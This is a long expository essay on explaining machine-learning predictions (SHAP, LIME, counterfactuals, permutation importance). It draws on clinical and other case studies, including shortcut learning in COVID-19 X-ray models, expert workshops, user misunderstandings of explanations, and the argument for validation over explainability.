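The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only those features are known. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the expected score once the features in S are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i. With two features, each fraction is one half. Including urea changes nothing because it adds 0 at every step.

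Urea gets no credit because the calculation fills in unknown features from all the patient records, regardless of what is already known about the patient. Lundberg and Lee present this as a simplification that assumes the features are independent. Their full definition uses only patients who match on the known features, and it would give urea some of the credit, since a patient's urea reveals her creatinine.

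Calculating SHAP values exactly becomes impractical as the number of features grows, because a model with 30 features has more than a billion possible sets. SHAP software therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. To rank features globally, analysts often average the size of each feature's SHAP value over all patients. In the example, this gives 5.5 for recent admission and 3.5 for creatinine. Burk and colleagues note that these averages measure effects on the model's output, whereas permutation importance measures effects on its error. A feature that the model uses badly can therefore rank high by average SHAP value but low by permutation importance.

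### Why the Shapley division appeals

Lundberg and Lee defend SHAP by listing properties that they think any such division should have. Local accuracy means that the features' shares and the starting value add up to the prediction, so a credit officer can use them to account for the whole score. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case receives no credit. Consistency means that if a new version of the model gives a feature at least as large an effect in every combination with the others, that feature's share must not fall. For example, if the hospital raised the weight of a recent admission from 8 points to 9, the admission's share for this patient would rise from 6.25 to 6.75.

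*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports that the only previous method for explaining single predictions of models built from decision trees could violate consistency. With that method, a hospital could update its model to rely more on creatinine and see creatinine's score go down.

According to Lundberg and Lee, the Shapley value is the only way to divide the prediction into a sum while satisfying all three properties. They base this on a theorem that the economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) objects that they did not prove the claim for explanations of models. The Shapley value is also unique only after someone has decided how to fill in the unknown features, so two analysts who choose differently can get different values.

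SHAP's properties make it hard to dismiss as arbitrary, but they don't show that it answers the nurse's question. Lundberg and Lee also report user studies in which SHAP values agreed with human intuition better than other methods did. This is evidence that the explanations seem plausible to people, but it doesn't show that they accurately describe how the model works.

### A simple approximation near one case

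Ribeiro and colleagues take another approach, called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). A model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply for cases close to a given patient. LIME creates thousands of variations of the patient's record and has the model score them. It then fits a short weighted sum of features to those scores, counting the variations most similar to the original record more heavily. The weights on the features are the explanation, and the analyst decides how many features the sum may contain.

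For the patient who scores 28, the answer depends on how quickly the weight falls off with distance. If all four kinds of patient count equally, the best-fitting sum gives 11 points for a recent admission and 7 for high creatinine. If patients who differ from her in only one feature count far more than those who differ in both, the figures approach 14 and 10. Both sums are valid, because a recent admission matters more for patients with high creatinine. The user has to know which neighbourhood the sum covers.

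Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb, and show that a particular choice of weights makes the same fitting procedure produce Shapley values. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves acknowledge two other limits. Even near one case, a model may be too irregular for any simple sum to fit, although LIME can measure how well the sum fits and report this to the user. The features used in the explanation may also be unable to express the model's reason. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", an explanation that can only highlight patches of the image cannot show that the tone is the reason.

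LIME exposed a flaw in a program that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program was right on 94% of test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Anyone who speaks English can spot the problem from the list of words, but not from the accuracy figure alone.

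Clinical researchers use LIME in a similar way to study individual mistakes. *Characterising risk of in-hospital mortality following cardiac arrest using machine learning* applies it to three patients, including one who died although the model predicted survival. For a patient with a predicted 83% chance of survival, the largest contribution came from a good motor response on a coma scale, which added about 21 percentage points in favour of survival. A minimum heart rate above 75 beats per minute contributed 8 points against survival.

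### The smallest change that alters the result

As an example of a counterfactual explanation, suppose again that the hospital arranges home visits for patients who score 23 or more. The patient who scores 28 would lose her visits if her creatinine were normal, which would lower her score to 18, or if she had had no recent admission, which would lower it to 14. Either change would be enough, so there are two correct explanations of the same result.

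Imrie and colleagues say that several counterfactuals together show different ways to reach another result, but a reader who sees only one may wrongly conclude that the features it leaves unchanged don't matter. They add that counterfactuals require few assumptions, since the analyst only has to enter altered cases and read the output.

Counterfactuals can also be combined into an overview of a model. For *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (2017), Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues spent a year working with doctors and data scientists at a New York hospital. Their model predicted from a patient's medications whether the hospital would admit her. For each patient, their software found the smallest set of medications whose removal would reverse the prediction. It then grouped patients with the same set and calculated how often the model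 was right in each group. Experts could see, for instance, that antibiotics decided the prediction for one group of patients and an anti-nausea drug with a salt solution decided it for another. They could then check whether each pattern made medical sense and how reliable it was.

### Which question each method answers

The four methods give different figures for high creatinine in the readmission example, and every figure is correct.

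| Method | Question it answers | Answer for high creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | How much does the error over all patients grow if their creatinine values are shuffled? | 29 squared points |
| Shapley value | How much of the gap between this patient's score and the average goes to creatinine? | 4.25 of 10.5 points |
| LIME | How much does creatinine add in a simple sum fitted near this patient? | Between 7 and 10 points, depending on the weights |
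| Counterfactual | What change would take this patient below the cut-off of 23? | Normal creatinine would be enough, and so would having no recent admission |

If the patient's kidneys recovered, her score would fall by 10 points, not by the Shapley value of 4.25. A nurse who expects a fall of 4.25 has mistaken the Shapley value for a counterfactual. Feature importance can also differ between a single prediction (local) and the whole model (global). *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) describes software that lets experts see both for the same model. In the demonstration, which uses a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, passenger class and sex mattered most for the two passengers examined, but sex was among the less influential features for the whole model.

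Often, though, the methods agree. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, published in September 2026, compares three explanation techniques on intensive-care models in four databases. The techniques agreed strongly on what drove predictions of death. For one model of time to discharge, which responded only weakly to any feature, they agreed on the main drivers but not on the minor ones. For a patient who died after the model had put his risk of death at 95%, the explanation highlighted a fall in blood pressure from 75 to 52, below the target of 65, and treatment with a drug that raises blood pressure. An intensive-care doctor would recognise these as signs that the patient was going into shock.

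None of the methods shows what causes the outcome. *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model* describes an intensive care model in which treatment with drugs that raise blood pressure increased patients' predicted risk of death. The importance score described the model correctly, and the predicted risk was higher because patients who receive these drugs are critically ill. A doctor who stopped the drugs to lower the risk would do harm. In *A retrospective study of mortality for perioperative cardiac arrests*, a history of high blood pressure looked protective in a SHAP analysis. The researchers describe this as an association in the model's behaviour that need not be causal.

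An unexpected score can still suggest a useful hypothesis. *Generating Complex Explanations for Artificial Intelligence Models* studies a model that predicts death among patients with severe mental illness. Deleting a past suicide attempt from a patient's record raised the predicted risk of death more than deleting almost anything else. The researchers treated this surprising result as a hypothesis to investigate with more patients.

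### The priest's visit

The best evidence for importance scores comes from cases where experts saw what a model used and recognised a fault. *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series* (Deasy, Liò and Ercole, 2020) describes the model that used priests' visits. The researchers tested whether a neural network could predict deaths in intensive care without anyone first choosing the relevant features. They gave it every charted observation, laboratory result and fluid measurement from the first 48 hours of about 21,000 stays in an American database. Dividing the numerical readings into ranges produced almost 32,000 possible inputs. The network updated its estimate every hour and learned a weight for each input, which the researchers could use to rank the inputs.

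The model did well on the usual measure. In 85% of pairs where one patient later died and the other survived, it gave the higher risk to the patient who died, compared with 72% and 76% for two standard severity scores.

The ranking showed where some of this performance might come from. The entries that strongly indicated death included instructions about whether to attempt resuscitation, the transfer of consent to a next of kin, and a visit by a priest. Staff and families usually take these steps when they already expect the patient to die. Deasy and colleagues call such entries tautologies and suggest that a clinician could ignore them and consider the next most important events. This is a serious problem for an early warning system, because an estimate that rises after a priest's visit reflects a judgment the doctors have already made. Abgrall and colleagues add that if visiting habits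 changed, wrong predictions could lead staff to act too slowly or intervene unnecessarily.

The case is well known, but there is little evidence behind it. Deasy and colleagues mention the priest in one sentence of their discussion and don't estimate there how much these entries improved the model's accuracy. The ranking was also part of the model's design, so the case supports showing experts which inputs a model relies on more than it supports using SHAP or LIME. Nor was the ranking always informative. For one hour of a patient's stay, when there were only six readings, it prioritized a note that he had no known drug allergies, and the researchers could not explain why.

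### The COVID-19 X-rays

The study of COVID-19 X-rays is much stronger evidence, because the researchers tested whether their explanations were true. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that the training images of infected patients came from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. A network could therefore score well by learning to recognise the source.

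DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such models using 408 images of infected patients from an online collection, compiled largely from figures in scientific articles, and about 112,000 images of other patients from one American hospital. The models did well on new images from these two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler models showed the same drop, as did a test that counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

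After seeing the drop, the researchers used explanation methods to find out what was wrong. They first made saliency maps, which score the importance of every pixel. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where signs of the disease appear. They also highlighted the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right, arrows drawn on the images, and the image edges. Other highlighted areas included the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, which radiologists do not routinely use to look for COVID-19.

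They then trained a second kind of network to redraw X-rays of uninfected patients to resemble those of infected patients, and vice versa. This is a visual counterfactual explanation. The redrawn images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often had different letters and borders too. The original models usually gave the redrawn images the opposite diagnosis, which suggests that the redrawing had changed most of the features they relied on.

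Finally, the researchers altered X-rays by hand. They swapped the left-right markers between the images of an infected and an uninfected patient. The swap raised the predicted odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 about a million-fold and lowered the infected patient's odds by a factor of almost 300. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the uninfected patient's odds by more than the marker had, and none lowered the infected patient's odds by more. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the infected group, also raised the odds sharply. These experiments test faithfulness. The published examples involve only a few images, but the effects are very large.

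DeGrave and colleagues also argue that testing a model in new hospitals would not have been enough, because some shortcuts work in more than one place. The difference in how patients were positioned, for example, appeared in both the American and the Spanish data, so it could have contributed to the performance the models kept in new hospitals. They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease, and that explanation methods should be a precondition for using such models in clinics.

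In an article by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computing school where the three researchers worked, DeGrave said it was safe to assume that clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether anyone had used it on patients.

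The people who recognised the faults in these two medical cases were unusual users. DeGrave and Janizek were training as both doctors and computer scientists, and Ercole worked in a hospital's anaesthesia department. They were also looking for problems and had time to follow them up. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the X-ray study covered hundreds of models and thousands of images. Janizek told the Allen School that a model might seem to behave well to someone who looked at a handful of X-rays, and that the problems became clear only over many. A radiologist who sees one saliency map with one patient's image has a much smaller chance of noticing them. Published successes also leave out the faults that experts looked at and missed, so they show that importance scores can expose a shortcut, but not how often.

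## The case for workshops, and what experts learn in them

DeGrave and Janizek could both compute an explanation and judge whether it made medical sense. In most hospitals and companies, different people have these skills, and they may never meet. Advocates of workshops want to bring them together. They see explanation as an exchange in which experts ask follow-up questions, tell the developers what the data mean, and get the model or its display changed.

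In a workshop, experts can ask follow-up questions, which they can't do with a chart. A nurse who reads that high creatinine added 4.25 points to a patient's score may want to know what the score would be if the patient's kidneys recovered. A developer in the room can enter a normal result and tell her it would be 18. This fits Miller's finding that people treat explanation as a conversation. The developer also learns from the ward staff, who may be the only people who know that nobody took a patient's blood.

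### What highlighted bytes mean to a network analyst

Developers' need for outside knowledge is easiest to see in a field where the features mean nothing to most people, such as network traffic. Computers exchange data in small packets, and network operators use trained models to identify which application, such as Skype or Netflix, sent each one. Encryption hides a packet's content but leaves some technical fields readable. These include port numbers, which direct the packet to the right program on each computer, and sequence numbers, which keep the packets in order.

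An importance method can highlight the bytes of a packet that led the model to classify it as Skype. In *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026) argue that these bytes mean little until someone who knows the protocols explains what they are for. If they hold a port number that the computer picked for one connection, the model has learned to recognise the session in which the traffic was recorded rather than Skype, and it will fail on new traffic.

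This danger exists in a dataset that researchers often use to compare such models. It contains traffic from 15 applications, and on average 87% of the combinations of ports and protocol occurred with only one application. A neural network that could not see the internet addresses still identified the application correctly 93.6% of the time. When the researchers also hid the ports and the numbers that keep packets in order, its accuracy fell to 50.2%. This may be partly because the altered packets were unlike any the network had trained on. But a simpler model that received only the two ports and the sequence number reached 93.3%, so these fields are enough to do well on the dataset. A network retrained without them reached 91.1%, so removing the shortcut lowered accuracy only slightly.

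Experts can also interpret what a model ignores. The model gave almost no importance to most of the encrypted content. A network analyst would expect this because well-encrypted data look like random noise, but someone without that knowledge might take it for a defect. Cherepanov and colleagues want experts to confirm such a finding before anyone acts on it. Developers can then shorten the input, which did not reduce accuracy in the group's earlier work.

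They have machine-learning specialists check whether an explanation is faithful and stable, and network specialists check whether the pattern makes sense and would hold on another network. The network specialists' answers can change how developers collect data, which fields they hide and whether an operator uses the model. The evidence for this division of work is less direct than the evidence for the shortcut, which came from an experiment that hid fields from the model. The account of what analysts contribute comes from interviews, earlier design projects and conversations with practitioners.

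### How to run a workshop

The published cases differ in procedure, but a hospital could combine their useful parts. Suppose it holds a workshop on the three-feature readmission model. The discharge nurse attends, along with a ward doctor, a kidney specialist and a developer who can run the model during the session. Someone who knows how the hospital's software fills in the record should also come. Organisers could easily forget this person, who may be the only one who knows that the software enters missing blood tests as normal.

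The organisers then choose the cases. A workshop may cover only about four patients in an hour, so this choice largely determines what the experts can learn. A few patients picked at random show how the model usually behaves, and a pair who differ in one feature shows how that feature affects the score. Patients whose scores surprised the staff are also worth including, as are some the model got wrong, although discussing a handful of mistakes cannot replace a full error review.

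Before seeing the model's score, each expert writes down her estimate and her reasons. If she sees the score first, she may adjust her estimate towards it without noticing, and then nobody can tell what she would have thought alone. The developer then shows the score and its explanation, and someone logs every disagreement and its cause. The log for three invented patients might look like this.

| Patient | Nurse's estimate | Model's score | What the discussion finds | Change |
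|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent admission, high creatinine, lives alone | 40 | 28 | The model receives nothing about the patient's home | The display lists what the score leaves out |
| Recent admission, failing kidneys, no blood test | 30 | 18 | The software entered creatinine as normal | The software marks the test as missing |
| Recent admission, high urea from dehydration, normal creatinine | 18 | 18 | The kidney specialist agrees that urea should not raise this score | None |

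The developers make the changes and rerun the model on the same patients, because fixing one score can change others. For example, a model that has only received "normal" or "high" has no rule for "missing", so the developers would have to add one.

The last step is to test what the experts understood, using new patients and with no developer to ask. Suppose the nurse receives a SHAP chart for a patient who scores 28, with 6.25 points for the recent admission and 4.25 for high creatinine. If she is asked which feature contributed more, she can read the answer from the chart. She should also be asked whether the patient would still get home visits, which need a score of 23, if the patient's creatinine were normal. A nurse who subtracts 4.25 from 28 gets 23.75 and answers yes, but the model would give 18, so the patient would lose the visits. The correct response is that the chart doesn't contain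 the answer, and a test without such questions wouldn't reveal the nurse's mistake.

### Psychologists and a screening model

A documented case from an internet psychiatry clinic in Denmark includes several of these steps. Patients apply for treatment themselves, and psychologists read their questionnaires before interviewing them. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) tried out a model that uses the questionnaires and personal details to choose among treatments for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia. They had trained it on records of 1,068 adults, using the treatments the clinic's psychologists had chosen as the correct answers.

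Five of the nine psychologists on the screening team took part, each in a one-on-one session with a researcher that lasted up to an hour. The researchers had invented four patients. The psychologists studied a patient's record and said which treatment they would recommend, then asked for the model's prediction and opened charts of the features for and against it. They thought aloud as they worked.

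One invented patient was afraid of bridges and heights. The psychologists usually rely on the total score of each questionnaire, and all his totals were low, so they found him hard to assess. The model recommended treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation was based mainly on his answer to a single question, where he said he had a phobia. Several psychologists were surprised, and one said they should have checked the fear questionnaire. They learned something about the patient from the explanation and could confirm it at once in his record. They noticed the oversight because they had given their own assessment first.

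The developers also learned from the psychologists. All five thought it a serious limitation that the model could not read what patients had written in their own words. One said a patient can look like a clear case of depression on the scores until the text shows that the clinic has to turn the application down. The model also didn't report how severe an illness was, and the psychologists wanted to be sure it considered suicide risk. One was comfortable with the model confirming that a patient should go on to an interview, but not with it turning anyone away.

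Some comments were about the display. One chart showed the questionnaire totals on a single axis even though the questionnaires had different maximum scores, so a long bar could just reflect a longer scale. Words worked less well than violin plots, which show the spread of possible predictions as a shape that is wide where the model is unsure. The psychologists kept confusing "confidence" and "uncertainty", even though the researchers had defined both terms at the start, but they interpreted the shapes correctly.

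It is harder to say whether the psychologists' trust was justified. They hadn't received any figures on the model's accuracy, and several said they trusted it because it agreed with them. One added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias. The model had also learned from the clinic's own past choices, so if the screening team shares a bad habit, the model has probably learned it too, and a psychologist with the same habit will find its reasoning sound.

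### Heart-failure staff compare three explanations

Experts can also help choose the form of explanation. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a planned early-warning system. The system would use seven laboratory values to estimate the risk that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen suddenly. The prototype model was trained on only 173 sets of results, which was enough to produce realistic explanations but not enough for use in patient care.

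Two senior cardiologists who had not helped to build the system first checked that the patient case and its explanations were medically plausible. In interviews lasting 27 to 43 minutes, every participant saw the same patient and three explanations of the same prediction, each after a short introduction. The explanations were a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and an "anchor", which is a rule stating that two of the patient's values were enough to place the patient in the high-risk band. The researchers varied the order of the explanations and asked about understanding, detail, usefulness and trust.

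Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP chart first, because they could take it in at a glance. Ten thought the two-value rule told them little they did not already know, and ten ranked it last. The counterfactual table interested many but took longer to read. Eight wanted a combination, and one suggested showing the SHAP chart by default and the table on a click. Participants also asked for additions that a developer might not think of, such as the normal range of each value and its trend over time, since a steep rise can matter more than a single high reading.

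The interviews also exposed misunderstandings. Six participants thought the three rows of the counterfactual table were measurements of one patient at successive times. Read that way, the table shows a patient getting better, when the rows are three separate hypothetical changes. Seven were unsure about some aspect of the favourite explanation, the SHAP chart, such as what a SHAP value is. Haas and colleagues report that a brief explanation cleared up the confusion about the chart's labels and units. That is a good reason to have someone in the room to explain the chart, although the only evidence that participants then understood it is that they said they did.

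Another answer suggests that some misunderstandings went unnoticed. When the interviewers asked what each explanation conveyed about the model's accuracy, nine participants responded favourably about the SHAP chart, which doesn't show how often the model is right. An implausible bar might give a cardiologist reason to doubt a prediction, but the bars can look plausible even when the prediction is wrong. Each participant saw only one patient, so nobody had the chance to see a convincing chart for a mistaken prediction.

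### How people fill the gaps in an explanation

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) investigated what people do when an explanation leaves out something they want to know. They call an explanation "leaky" if readers need to know details it hides in order to interpret it correctly. The term comes from software development, where a simplified tool is leaky if its users still need to know how it works underneath.

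They began with nine lay people who had applied for a credit card at some time but had no training in machine learning. In sessions of 70 to 90 minutes, these participants looked at an applicant called Alex, to whom a neural network with six features had given a score of 31 for a higher credit limit. They saw a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation, and curves showing how Alex's score would change if one feature varied while the others stayed fixed. They had two minutes with each explanation before answering four questions:

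- Which three features had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did Alex's current value of a given feature raise or lower it?
- Would the score rise or fall if that feature increased?
- What could Alex change to reach a score of 50?

None of the three explanations answers all four questions. The SHAP chart, for instance, answers only the first two. The participants generally read the explanations correctly, but when an explanation lacked the answer to a question, they seldom said so and instead assumed something about how it worked. Four of the nine used the SHAP chart to say what would happen if a feature increased. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and Alex should raise them. But a feature can also contribute negatively because its value is too high. If the network penalised applicants with many loans, following this advice would lower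 Alex's score.

The other explanations caused similar errors. Seven participants assumed the features in the smallest counterfactual change were the most important. All nine ranked the features by the shape or steepness of the curves, which do not measure how much each feature contributed to Alex's current score.

Showing all three explanations together gave participants the information to answer every question, but did not reliably correct these beliefs. People tended to choose the explanation they liked best and use the others to confirm it. One participant had ranked the features from the curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to agree, and concluded that the curves were a valid way to rank them. The researchers then provided a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. Participants found the information more easily, but several kept their original mistake because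 the chatbot never explained the error.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and shows an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, in groups of 51 to 54. Some people saw either a SHAP chart or the curves, with a short note on what they showed, and had no chatbot. Others also had a chatbot that stated the explanation's limits, and the rest had the full version, which added the second explanation. Those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants.

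Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without help. The explanation contained the answers to only four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| What people had beforehand | SHAP chart: correct when it held the answer | SHAP chart: correct when it did not | Curves: correct when they did not hold the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
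| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Explanation, with its limits stated | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Limits stated and a second explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who had learned about the limits also improved on the questions that could be answered from the chart. Choosing "cannot tell" more often would have lowered their scores on those questions, so they probably understood the chart better. Some of the benefit may have come from practice, since people without a chatbot finished in about 10 minutes on average and those with one took about 16. The two chatbot groups spent almost the same time, which makes the comparison between them more reliable, and in that comparison the second explanation clearly helped. Minutes after using the full chatbot, people still got about a third of the unanswerable questions about the SHAP chart wrong.

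Most of these people knew little about AI, and Xuan and colleagues want researchers to repeat the test with experts. Technical training does not seem to protect people from such errors. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues, which found that data scientists widely misused tools for interpreting models, and another in which practitioners' expectations of local importance scores conflicted with what the methods assume. A doctor or credit officer might do better than a lay person because she is used to asking what a test can and cannot show, or worse because her knowledge helps her construct a convincing story. Expertise in the subject is not enough to prevent errors, since the six heart-failure professionals mistook three separate rows for a time series.

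The chatbot mentioned a limitation only when a user's question went beyond the explanation, and a developer running a workshop can do the same. Listing every limitation in advance would have left users to work out which ones mattered. By the researchers' rough count, more than three-quarters of the questions people typed went beyond the explanation on the screen, so the chance to do this will come up often.

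### Taking importance for a cause

Readers of an importance score can reach a false conclusion about causes in two steps. They first assume that changing the feature would change the model's output by the amount shown, as the nurse did when she subtracted 4.25 points. They then assume that changing the output would change what happens to the patient. A counterfactual explanation avoids the first error, but readers can still make the second.

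In interviews by Haas and colleagues, experts faced this second step. In the counterfactual table, the predicted risk fell when haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, was higher. One cardiologist thought the table showed which treatments to pursue to lower the patient's risk. Another warned that it might lead someone to give a blood transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. NT-proBNP, which a strained heart releases into the blood, strongly affected the prediction, but a third participant pointed out that doctors cannot directly influence it. One scenario contained a sodium level that a cardiologist considered incompatible with life.

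These people spoke to the researchers one at a time, so the cardiologist who drew treatment advice from the table never heard the warning about transfusions. In a group, a colleague could have corrected the mistake. Developers could also prevent some of these mistakes by excluding impossible values from the display and labelling each feature as something doctors can treat or only measure. Labelling a feature as treatable wouldn't show that treating it helps, because that requires evidence from trials or other research on causes.

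### Taking one case for a general rule

People easily mistake a local explanation for a description of the whole model. All nine lay participants assumed the curves for Alex would have the same shape for other applicants. One of them looked at a SHAP chart for Alex and then at a ranking for the whole model, and found the difference "very confusing".

The readmission model shows how far this can mislead. For the patient who scores 28, high creatinine has a Shapley value of 4.25. A second patient, who also has high creatinine but no recent admission, scores 14. If we learn her creatinine first, the expected score rises from 17.5 to 21. If we first learn that she had no recent admission, the expected score is 12, and her creatinine then raises it to 14. Her Shapley value for creatinine is the average of these two increases, 3.5 and 2, which is 2.75. The same laboratory result therefore has a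 different Shapley value for each patient, although the model is the same. Replacing it with a normal result would lower the first patient's score by 10 points and the second's by only 4.

A nurse who had seen only the first patient might expect high creatinine to matter as much for everyone. This is why pairs of patients are useful in a workshop. If she sees both charts side by side, she can ask why they differ, and the developer can explain that the model adds 6 points for the combination. Network analysts also need to see more than one case. Cherepanov and colleagues observe that practitioners often want to know how a model treats a whole application, which they cannot learn from an explanation of one packet. Analysts can combine many local explanations into an overview, but the different ways of doing so emphasise different things.

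### Why a satisfaction survey does not measure understanding

Developers often finish by asking experts what they thought of the explanations. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for a model that detects abnormal heartbeats in recordings from a wearable device. A language model turned the detector's SHAP values into short written reports. Twelve practising cardiologists saw explanations of normal and abnormal heartbeats and rated their agreement with five statements about the explanations. The researchers conclude that the explanations were clear and plausible, and 11 of the 12 cardiologists reported more trust in the system.

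With so few people, the share among all cardiologists could be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. A larger survey would narrow this range, but it would not show whether the cardiologists understood the model. A cardiologist can agree that a report is clear and still be unable to predict what the model would do with a slightly different heartbeat. Greater trust is also not a success in itself, because the aim is for cardiologists to rely on the model appropriately.

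Khalid and colleagues also rely on plausibility when they conclude that the model had not learned misleading patterns. The features with the highest importance were ones that a cardiologist would examine first, such as the time the electrical signal takes to spread through the heart's main chambers. This is encouraging, but the COVID-19 models used medically plausible features alongside their shortcuts.

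Reported and actual use of explanations can differ widely, as they did with a nurse-scheduling system at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six months of manual scheduling with six months of the new system, among 156 nurses in eight departments. A trained model predicted how much work each nurse could take on, and an optimisation program then assigned the shifts. Nurses received an hour of training, including how to read SHAP values, and could look up explanations of their own assignments.

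Average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Of the 156 nurses surveyed, 122 said the explanations had helped them understand their shifts, and 111 said the explanations had increased their trust. But only 82 looked at the explanations regularly, meaning at least once in each scheduling period. So at least 40 nurses said the explanations had helped them but did not look at them regularly. Some may have looked occasionally, or a manager may have shown them one. Others may have been pleased with the new system and answered every question about it favorably.

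They had reasons to be pleased that were unrelated to SHAP. The schedule met 88% of shift preferences, up from 72%, and new nurses no longer worked more than their share of nights and weekends. Nurses who viewed the explanations more often were also more satisfied (correlation 0.46), but Shia and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied nurses may have been more inclined to look. They also acknowledge that they counted views without testing whether nurses understood the explanations.

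A test might have uncovered a basic misunderstanding of what the SHAP values explained. They explained the model that predicted each nurse's capacity for work, but the optimisation program also considered minimum staffing, legal rest periods and the preferences of colleagues. A nurse who asks why she is working on Saturday night may read that it was because of her low fatigue score, when the main reason was that the ward was short of someone with her skills. One manager said that complaints about unfair schedules had fallen because she could show people the explanation. That benefits a hospital, but complaints could also fall if nurses accepted an explanation that left out the main reason for their shift.

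The online study by Xuan and colleagues measured both understanding and opinion. People who had used the full chatbot recognised the limits of the SHAP chart more than twice as often as people who had seen the chart alone, but the groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found it to understand. People who had learned about the chart's limits without receiving a second explanation understood it better than people who knew nothing of those limits, but rated it as less detailed, possibly because they now knew what was missing. A hospital that chose between these two versions by that rating would pick the one its staff were more likely to misread. It could avoid this by adding a few questions with known answers to the survey, including some that the explanation cannot answer.

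## The case for relying on tests and error review

A hospital could spend months improving the charts that explain a model and checking whether staff can read them. Some people would rather spend that time testing the model. They think a nurse should rely on a readmission score because it has predicted well for patients like hers, and that knowing which patients it predicts badly for matters much more than knowing how the model arrived at the score.

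The philosopher London observes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that statistical methods often outperform clinicians at diagnosis and prediction, and that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at these tasks. If so, a nurse who rejects a score because its reasons look odd to her will often replace a better judgment with a worse one. Statistical methods don't always do better, though. Clinicians in the Dallas study ranked patients about as well as the readmission model did, which only a test could have shown.

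### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain, because they had evidence that patients got better. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without knowing quite why it helps. By the same reasoning, a doctor may act on a model's score even if she can't follow the calculation, provided someone has tested the model thoroughly.

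Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting explanations that sounded right. Surgeons used to perform very extensive operations for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because people taking the supplements were developing lung cancer and dying at higher rates.

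These were theories about disease, whereas a SHAP chart describes a model. But knowing which features a model uses may not help a doctor treat anyone. One study of heart-failure patients linked a negative cocaine test to a higher risk of readmission. Perhaps doctors order the test when something about the patient already worries them. A doctor who learned of the link would know something true about the predictions but not how to treat her patient.

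The comparison with drugs also suggests how to test a model. Regulators approve a drug for particular uses, and a hospital could allow a model only for decisions it has been tested on. For example, ranking patients correctly by their risk of returning to hospital doesn't show which of them a home visit would help. Testers would try the model in several hospitals, compare it with the best alternative, and then run a trial that measures what happens to patients. They would repeat the checks as patients and treatments changed.

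Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods for explaining single cases can fail in ways that mislead decisions about individual patients. People want explanations to help them decide whether to trust a model, and Ghassemi and colleagues consider rigorous validation a more direct way to find out. Internal validation tests a model on held-back patients from the same source as its training data, and external validation tests it on patients from elsewhere. Ghassemi and colleagues caution against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable.

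The wrongly flagged patient in the British workshops illustrates the objection. His chart listed clinically valid reasons for the flag, so a doctor who relied on it would have had no warning that the flag was wrong. But the objection is to using explanations to decide about one patient, so developers could accept it and still use importance scores to look for shortcuts in the model.

### What tests leave out

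A model's output depends on the details of each patient's record, whereas an aspirin tablet contains the same chemical for everyone. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) point out that a model can't use clinical knowledge to tell which of those details reflect disease. A hospital that changes its laboratory equipment or record software may therefore change the model's scores even though nothing about its patients has changed.

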